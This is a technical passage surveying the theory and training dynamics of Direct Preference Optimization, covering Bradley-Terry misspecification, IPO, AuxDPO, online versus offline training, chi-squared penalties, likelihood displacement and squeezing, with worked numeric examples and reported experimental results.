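The DPO loss on held-out pairs was little help in choosing a combination. Its rank correlation with benchmark results was only 0.10 to 0.18, and for the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. This may be partly because β rescales the loss, but even at a fixed β the correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on the model's size. Mahadik and colleagues found chat benchmarks more consistently useful for choosing, and the first 20–30% of a run was often enough to rank the combinations usefully.

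## When DPO and reward maximisation give the same model

DPO is derived from KL-penalised reward maximisation, and the two methods produce the same model when there is unlimited data on every response and no limit on what the reward model and the policy can represent. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this is true even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that the logistic regression has a finite solution. In that case, both methods fit the same inaccurate reward, which makes their shared optimum less useful. The two methods can produce different models when data is missing or the policy is limited in what it can represent.

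### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

A reward can represent a ranking if judges can compare any two responses and their preferences are transitive, as Zeng and colleagues explain. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter because it also requires odds to multiply. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, or odds of 4 to 1, then A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or probability 16/17 ≈ 0.941. If judges prefer A to C only 80% of the time, the majority preference still ranks the responses A, B, C, but no three rewards give these probabilities under the model.

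Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from the model. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′. For three responses, they add up the log-odds around the triangle:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A).

If each f is a difference between two rewards, every reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triangle, setting r(y) = f(y, C) for some fixed response C gives rewards that reproduce all the log-odds. In the example the sum is log 4 + log 4 − log 4 = 1.386.

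The triangle-curl, I, is the average square of this sum over three responses drawn independently. Wills and colleagues compare DPO's loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows the probability for every pair. The smallest possible excess is at most

(1/8) × (the network's mean squared error) + I/24.

A larger network can make the error in the first term, measured against the best available reward differences, as small as we like. The second term depends only on the preferences. Even the best reward differences have a mean squared error of I/3 relative to the true log-odds, and an error in the log-odds adds at most an eighth of its square to the logistic loss. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess is at least δ²I/6, whatever the size of the network. With a finite dataset, estimation error adds further terms.

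In the example with equally likely responses, I is 0.427. The best Bradley-Terry fit predicts a preference probability of 0.725 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.875 for A over C. Its excess loss is 0.0115 nats, between the limits of about 0.001 and 0.018. The fit ranks all three responses correctly, but it exaggerates the preference for A over C and understates the other two. At β = 1, DPO would multiply the odds of A against C by 7, although judges favour A by only 4 to 1.

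The theory excludes unanimous preferences because their log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from preference data to future work, so a developer cannot yet use the theorem to work out how much is lost with a particular dataset.

Combining different people's rankings is one likely cause of the problem. Suppose three judges rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so neither method changes their relative probabilities.

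In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same cycle to study the features from which a reward model computes its score. They split the excess loss into one part for differences that the features miss and another for preferences that no reward can reproduce. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles. In their experiments, the total excess loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. Cycles alone cannot explain this, because a model with richer features can give the extra ones no weight and match a simpler model's scores, so adding features cannot raise the best attainable loss. The extra loss probably comes from limited data or imperfect fitting.

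### Unanimous preferences and IPO

If every judge prefers "Yes indeed" to "Yes", the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference exactly only with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss keeps falling as the difference between the implicit rewards grows, so at its exact minimum "indeed" follows "Yes" with probability 1. This holds for every β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference.

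Unanimous preferences are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. When a dataset has only one verdict per pair, every observed preference is unanimous. A network shares its weights across pairs, so conflicting verdicts on similar pairs can limit how strongly it fits each one, as can stopping training early. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives extra protection. Developers usually regularise it, which keeps its reward differences finite and lets the KL penalty work as intended. DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model.

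Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), uses a response's win rate as its reward. It maximises the probability that a response from the policy beats one from a fixed distribution μ, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The optimum is again a tilted distribution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(win rate of y against μ / β).

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. Bradley-Terry rewards instead correspond to log-odds, so raising the probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91.

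IPO can also learn directly from pairs. Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, without the factor β. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

The value 1/(2β) is the average of two targets for h, 1/β and 0. At the optimum, h for any two responses is the difference between their win rates, divided by β. The data contain only individual verdicts, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that replacing the difference with 1 for a win or 0 for a loss leaves the optimum unchanged if both responses are drawn independently from μ. Each comparison then counts once in each order, contributing (h − 1/β)² and h². Their sum is smallest when h = 1/(2β).

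Suppose the dataset compares only "Yes indeed" and "Yes". At β = 1, the exact minima give these probabilities of "indeed" after "Yes", starting from 0.300:

| Share of judges who prefer "Yes indeed" | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.462 | 0.336 |
| 0.8 | 0.632 | 0.367 |
| 0.99 | 0.977 | 0.412 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.414 |

The same β has a different effect in the two columns because the rewards have different units. At β = 0.1, IPO would raise the probability to 0.985 for a unanimous preference. Unlike in DPO, β still controls the result in IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this by training small policies with three possible responses and a consistent ranking. DPO put all the probability on the winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

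Another of their examples is less convincing. Among four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the other two. They report that, at β = 0.1, IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first. But if all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, which are 2.25 for the fourth and 1.49 for the first, so the exact DPO minimum would also favour the fourth. The reported result probably reflects the sampling of pairs or unfinished training.

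IPO has a different objective from DPO, so it does not make DPO's answer more accurate. Its optimum also depends on the opponent, μ. If the policy itself replaces μ as the opponent, a cycle becomes a game between two copies of the model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a proof that minimising the IPO loss on such online data is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

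### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

Even if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and data are unlimited, the network may not be able to represent π*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(true preference ‖ implied preference),

where the sum runs over pairs and n is the number of times that the dataset compares each pair. If the policy can match every preference, all the terms are zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the counts decide which preferences it matches best.

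Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

The reference has θ = 0, so all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. The policy cannot make response 2 more probable without making response 1 less probable.

Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards by βθ, so DPO sets θ = 1/β. This fits those comparisons perfectly, but it also makes the best response less probable. Other mixtures of comparisons lead elsewhere. At β = 10:

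| Training | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 and 3 | 0.100 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 and 2 | −0.050 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 1.017 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 2 and 3 | −0.200 | 0.269, 0.402, 0.329 | 1.073 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.043 | 0.319, 0.348, 0.333 | 1.015 |
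| Reward maximisation with KL penalty | −0.053 | 0.316, 0.351, 0.333 | 1.018 |

Reward maximisation with the true rewards moves θ in the opposite direction from DPO in the second row. Near the reference, the gradients of the three log-probabilities with respect to θ are 1, −1 and 0, so increasing θ changes the expected reward at a rate of (1 × 1 − 2 × 1 + 0 × 0)/3 = −1/3. The average squared gradient is 2/3, so the KL divergence is about θ²/3. For large β, the best θ is therefore about −1/(2β). Reward maximisation weights each response by its probability under the reference, not by how often it appears in comparisons.

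The example gives reward maximisation an advantage, however, because it receives the true rewards. If the reward model could express only rewards of the form (t, −t, 0), comparisons between responses 1 and 3 would give it (1, −1, 0). Maximising that reward would lead to θ = 1/β, the same bad answer as DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a general result of this kind. If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy, both methods have the same optimum, however few or badly chosen the comparisons are. (With a reference model, the proof also assumes that the policy can represent the unrestricted optimum.)

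### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response. The adjustments must satisfy

Σ_y π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

which ensures that they do not affect the reward-maximising step near the reference. In the example, this requires δ to be the same for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards then split into an implicit part and an adjustment:

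(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The implicit part gives βθ = −0.5, or θ = −1/(2β), which is the right step. With unlimited data, AuxDPO finds this step even if comparisons between responses 1 and 3 are far more common than the others. But it needs some comparisons with response 2, because without them the data determine only that βθ + δ = 1, which any θ can satisfy.

For a real dataset of n pairs, AuxDPO trains 2n extra numbers together with the network and uses a penalty to enforce the condition approximately. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It distinguished correct or preferred answers from worse ones more accurately than DPO in all 12 comparisons. They also measured how often Llama 3.1 8B generated the correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

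| Method | Trained on general preference data | Trained on part of MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These are large gains, but the theory may not explain them. A language model usually has far more parameters than its dataset has responses, so the gradients for different responses are likely to be linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the sampled condition exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. Any benefit would then have to come from adjustments that violate the condition but that the penalty still allows. Comparing these with random adjustments of the same size would help to show whether their direction matters.

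### Responses outside the data

A flexible policy creates a different problem, since comparisons cannot determine the probabilities of responses missing from the dataset. In the four-response example, comparing only "Yes indeed" with "Yes" does not determine the probability that a response opens with "Yes". A KL penalty calculated over the policy's own responses would constrain that probability, because raising it from 0.565 to 0.99 increases the first token's contribution to the KL divergence from 0.0025 to 0.46 nats.

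*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this gap to separate offline methods, which train on a fixed set of responses, from online methods, which also sample from the policy during training. Suppose three responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the first two have a true reward of zero. At β = 1, a policy with log-ratios of −0.1 for both is nearly right on every response in the data. But it gives each of them a probability of only 0.452. The remaining 0.095 goes to the third response, which the reference never produces, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

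A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability causes a similar problem. If the reference gives the third response probability 10⁻⁹, the policy's KL divergence is 1.66 nats, although the policy still fits the comparisons almost perfectly. The DPO loss would be the same even if the third response were gibberish.

Song and colleagues say that the reference model has global coverage if π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant C for every policy π. If DPO's implicit rewards have mean squared error ε on responses from the reference model, DPO falls short of the optimal KL-penalised objective by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. Global coverage with a reasonable C is unrealistic for long text. If one possible response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, C must be at least 10⁵⁰ to cover a policy that always produces it.

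Online reward maximisation needs a similar limit only for policies near the reference. Suppose that the learned reward always lies between −R and R. The best policy scores at least as well as the reference, so its gain in reward, which is at most 2R, must pay for its KL penalty:

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

The argument requires a bounded reward. Developers can clip a reward model's output, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

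Gopalan and colleagues object that Song and colleagues show only that a bad policy could fit the data, not that DPO would find it. In their own example, DPO fails despite global coverage with C = 3. The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues assume that the implicit rewards are accurate on the reference's responses, which is impossible for the one-parameter policy in the example.

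Experiments provide some evidence that the missing penalty matters. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds to DPO a KL penalty calculated on fresh responses from the policy, which need no preference labels. When they trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO reduced the KL from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. With Pythia 1.4B, the KL fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO's win rates were still lower than those published for PPO, so controlling the KL is probably only part of the advantage of online training.

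### A chi-squared penalty

A small KL does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the data. Raising the total probability of a set of responses from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ costs only about 0.002 nats, as in the example of extreme rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that we need a penalty that grows faster. They measure a policy's coverage by

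C^π = E_{y∼π}[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, while C^π averages the ratio itself. In the example, the ratio is 10⁸ for one draw in 10,000, so C^π is about 10,000. Subtracting 1 from C^π gives the chi-squared divergence.

Their method, χPO, combines the two penalties. Write z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and subtract β times the KL plus half the chi-squared divergence from the expected reward. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y|x) to zero gives

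r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

That term cancels in a comparison, just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. The main change to the DPO loss is therefore replacing log z with z + log z.

With the KL penalty alone, a reward advantage of 10β multiplies a response's relative probability by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Under χPO, if ordinary responses have z close to 1, the better response has z ≈ 8.8. In the four-response example at β = 1, the optimal probability of "indeed" is 0.46 under χPO, compared with 0.55 under the KL penalty alone and 0.38 under the reference.

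Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's own coverage, whereas earlier guarantees for DPO and PPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy the network can represent. They conclude that better algorithms can prevent some of the harm from incomplete data. But their guarantee is weak when the best policy often produces responses that the reference almost never produces. It also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and they prove that no method can give the same kind of guarantee for general preferences.

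The penalty is also severe for long responses. If each token's probability rises by 1% relative to the reference, a 1,000-token response has z = 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000. A developer may therefore need a much smaller β than for DPO, which would weaken the protection on shorter responses.

### Why sampling can help when it adds no preference data

If online training uses a reward model trained on the same comparisons as DPO, sampling more responses cannot add information about what people prefer, because the reward model's scores for them are based on those comparisons. Swamy and colleagues asked why online training still tends to do better, and found evidence against several explanations that rely on a single factor, such as better regularisation or a wider range of data for the reward model.

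They favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier than producing one. The logical formula with 100 variables is an extreme case, since its solution is easy to check but hard to find. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model may learn it from a modest dataset. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. DPO has to find a good policy directly among all those that fit the comparisons, including many that correspond to complicated and implausible rules.

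This explanation is consistent with the proof that both methods have the same optimum. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and identical sets of possible rewards, while the explanation concerns which solution training finds with limited data and computation. The explanation also predicts that online training should help less on tasks where producing a good answer is as easy as recognising one.

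In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the role of the reward model more directly. They used Anthropic's dialogue data but replaced the human judges with a reward model based on Mistral 7B, so the true preferences were known and followed Bradley-Terry. For offline DPO, they trained Pythia models on the resulting pairs. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate reward model on the same pairs, then used it to select the best and worst of several new responses from the policy for further DPO training. This went on for three rounds. Both the policy and the new reward model started from the same supervised fine-tuned model.

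The separate reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. Zhang and colleagues also flipped preference labels at random. DPO's implicit reward could memorise these labels, but the separate reward model could not. This supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that a reward model protects against overfitting.

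They then trained a policy offline with the reward model's probabilities as soft labels. If the reward model gives the preferred response a 70% chance of winning, for instance, the target moves towards 0.7 instead of staying at 1. This method, DP3O, needs no new responses. The results for Pythia 2.8B, averaging win rates against the starting model and the dataset's preferred responses, were:

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
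|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The remaining difference of nearly five points suggests that new responses helped too, although Zhang and colleagues call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's. Soft labels from DPO's own implicit reward worked less well than those from the separate reward model.

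In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, DPO fails even with unlimited data because its policy is too limited. In this experiment, DPO's implicit reward is so flexible that it can fit noise in a finite dataset. A larger network would help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

Online training also depends on the quality of the reward model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with some of the preference labels reversed:

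| Method | No reversed labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

When 45% of the labels are reversed, they contain little information and the reward model is often wrong. Iterative DPO treats the reward model's choices of best and worst response as certain, so each round can reinforce wrong choices. The average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third.

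## Why preferred responses can lose probability in training

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities in a pair, so both can fall while the loss improves. Suppose the data contains only one pair, with "Yes indeed" preferred to "Yes". A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.026 and 0.030 has the same loss as the tilted distribution at β = 1, which gives them 0.261 and 0.304. That policy can put its remaining 0.94 on any other text.

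Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for the practical version of this problem, in which training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

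### When one gradient step can lower the preferred response

Suppose every whole response has its own logit. A DPO step on one pair then adds some c > 0 to the preferred response's logit, subtracts c from the rejected one's and leaves the others alone. The new probability of the preferred response is

π(y_w) e^c / [π(y_w) e^c + π(y_l) e^(−c) + 1 − π(y_w) − π(y_l)].

The denominator is a weighted average of e^c, e^(−c) and 1, so it is less than e^c, and the preferred response always gains probability. With c = 0.5, "Yes indeed" rises from 0.180 to 0.312, "Yes" falls from 0.420 to 0.268, and the other two responses each rise from 0.200 to 0.210.

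Other pairs in the training data can lower the probability of a preferred response. Suppose "No indeed" is preferred to "Yes indeed" in one pair, and "Yes indeed" is preferred to "No" in another. The two pushes on "Yes indeed" cancel, but its probability still falls from 0.180 to 0.171 because "No indeed" gains more probability than "No" loses.

Shared parameters can lower the preferred response's probability even when training uses a single pair. Suppose one weight, t, adds t to the logit of "indeed" after "Yes" and subtracts 2t from the logit of the opening "Yes". Raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the probability of the preferred response, "Yes indeed", from 0.180 to 0.091 and that of the rejected response, "Yes", from 0.420 to 0.078. The loss still falls from 0.693 to 0.313, and responses that open with "No" now have 83% of the total probability.

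For a general network, let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small DPO step changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to

‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The preferred response therefore loses probability when the rejected response's gradient points in a similar direction and is long enough. In the example with t, the gradients are −0.1 and −1.1, which gives 0.01 − 0.11 = −0.10. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive this formula for a broad class of preference losses and find that the two gradients usually do point in similar directions during fine-tuning.

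### Token vectors and opposite meanings

Razin and colleagues study where the preferred response's lost probability goes. A token's logit is the inner product of the context vector h and the token's stored vector W. If both responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. This move changes each token's logit according to how well its vector aligns with that direction, and another token's vector may align better than the preferred token's.

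A toy vocabulary with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. The pair prefers "No" to "Never", and the direction is (1, 0) − (1.5, 1) = (−0.5, −1):

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −0.50 | 0.800 | 0.655 |
| Never | (1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.50 | 0.150 | 0.334 |

In this example, "Never" is a stronger form of "No", so moving the context vector away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". The table keeps the token vectors fixed. Training them too would help raise the probability of "No", so the theorem shows which pairs have the strongest downward effect on the preferred token's probability, not that every preferred token will lose probability. The theorem also treats context vectors as free parameters, whereas a real network computes them from shared weights.

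To test this on real models, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-token answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Pair | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
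| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

The largest drop in probability is harmless, because the model still answers yes, with different capitalization or a leading space. The drop is dangerous when the preferred and dispreferred responses have similar meanings. Researchers had previously attributed such drops to long responses, multiple training examples, limited model capacity or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, because the preferred response also lost probability in training with a single prompt, one-token responses and no initial fine-tuning.

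### The CHES score

For longer responses, the context vectors matter as well. The gradient with respect to the stored token vectors contains one context vector for each position, so the inner product of two responses' gradients is a sum over pairs of positions. Each term is the inner product of two context vectors, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive and set them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

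CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the context vectors from which the model predicts each response's tokens. This is the condition for a falling preferred response again, with context vectors in place of full gradients. If H_w = (2, 1), a rejected response with H_l = (3, 1) gives a score of 7 − 5 = 2, and one with H_l = (0, 3) gives 3 − 5 = −2. The first pair carries more risk.

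To test the CHES score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The log-probabilities of preferred responses rose in the lowest-scoring group, but fell in the others, with larger drops in groups with higher scores. Neither the edit distance between the preferred and rejected responses nor the similarity of their final context vectors predicted displacement. But CHES partly measures length. Over 99% of the inner products between context vectors in Llama 3 8B are positive, so a long rejected response tends to get a high score.

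### Training a model to refuse less

One experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct and unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. The model generated two responses to each prompt. A judge model preferred refusals to compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but it cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

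In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training to prefer one refusal over another lowered the probability of both and raised the probability of compliant answers. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers also caused a drop.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in the preferred response's probability and increased refusals. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred response's log-probability, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less. However, the filtering discarded 95% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so selecting those pairs might give much of the same benefit.

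Other researchers keep the similar pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) orders the training examples with a curriculum and reports better results on Llama 3 8B than with either of two losses that include supervised terms. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses these pairs as comparison signals instead of fitting a DPO-style loss to them.

### The squeezing effect

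The push against the rejected response can also concentrate probability on whatever was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. A gradient step of size η that lowers log p_l changes the logits by

−η(1 − p_l) for the rejected token, and +η pᵢ for every other token i.

The most probable tokens get the largest increases. With η = 1 and four tokens:

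| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.103, mostly taken from B and C. If B is the preferred token in some similar context, it loses probability even though nothing pushed it down directly. Pushing down the likely token A instead raises the probability of all three alternatives.

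Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single prediction with no positive push, the most probable other token always gains probability from a negative step of this kind. In DPO, if both responses share the same context and have free logits, the terms +η pᵢ and −η pᵢ cancel, which is why one step with separate logits always raised the probability of the preferred response. After the two responses diverge, each context gets only one of the two pushes, so squeezing becomes possible.

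In experiments with Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the preferred responses, the rejected ones, paraphrases of both and unrelated sentences all lost probability during DPO. The log-probability of the most probable token at each position of the preferred response, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. This rise shows that the next-token distributions became much more peaked. The top tokens do not form a response that the model would generate, since each one is predicted from the preferred text and not from the previous top tokens. According to *SPS* (2026), the same peaking can happen in reinforcement learning when negative updates are applied to tokens that are already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a score for identifying harmful tokens in GRPO before the update.

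Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already improbable, as it often is when another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This made the model slightly worse at first, with a win rate of 47% against the usual procedure. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

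### Weakening the push on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1. Compared with a DPO step, this changes the preferred log-probability by (1 − f) times a weighted average of ⟨s_w, s_l⟩. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so the change usually raises the preferred log-probability relative to DPO, but it also reduces the margin between the responses. Some of the similarity between preferred and rejected responses comes from poor data, such as an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses are "Female."

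Chen and colleagues work out how much rebalancing a pair needs. Let d_w and d_l be the weights that the loss puts on the two gradients, and let ρ > 0 be the cosine of the angle between them. The preferred response holds or gains probability while the rejected one holds or loses it when

ρ ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖/(ρ ‖s_w‖).

If s_w = (1, 0) and s_l = (2, 1), the ratio must be between 2 and 2.5 for the preferred response to gain probability and the rejected one to lose it. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses lose probability. DPO-Shift's ratio is 1/f, which is still too low when f is close to 1, as Yang and colleagues recommend. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration keeps adjusting the ratio towards ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, which is about 2.24 here, using gradients from the output layer to save time.

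With DPO, calibration raised Mistral 7B's average score over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Much of that gain came from correcting a failure, since uncalibrated DPO had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, about what guessing would give. Models trained with five other losses already averaged about 36 without calibration, and calibration barely changed their scores. On Qwen2.5 7B, calibration raised DPO's average only from 44.8 to 45.3.

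Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only when the rejected response has become improbable. Their Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

g = σ(50(s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.993 and the loss is nearly ordinary DPO. At s = 0.05 it is 0.076. With the gate almost closed, the loss mainly rewards raising the preferred response, much like a supervised term. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and a different threshold.

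They compared several remedies on Pythia 410M with Anthropic's dialogue data. The numbers are changes in log-probability, in nats:

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
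| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Ren and Sutherland's procedure did not stop the preferred responses from losing probability here, so something else must explain its better win rates, perhaps the smaller loss on unrelated responses. Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did almost as well as gating. Gate-DPO increased the log-probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but ordinary DPO hardly lowered it for LLaMA 7B on the dialogue data (−0.06) and raised it on UltraFeedback (+1.13). The evidence that gating improves the text itself is weak, with win rates of 52% to 69% on 30 prompts.

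### Restricting the pair's total probability

A supervised term, −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), does distinguish the two policies from the start of this section. Before multiplying by λ, it is 1.34 for the policy that gives "Yes indeed" a probability of 0.261 and 3.65 for the one that gives it 0.026. But the term keeps decreasing until the probability reaches 1, so it always favors a higher probability. DPOP, a DPO variant from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the preferred response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model.

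Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, restrict the total for the pair instead. In its simplest form, their penalty is

λ (log{[π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)]})².

Without λ, the penalty is 0.004 for the policy with probabilities 0.261 and 0.304, and 5.6 for the one with 0.026 and 0.030. It is exactly zero for 0.277 and 0.323, which add up to the original 0.60. The penalty therefore prevents the collapse but introduces a slight bias, because the true optimum moves a little probability to "No indeed".

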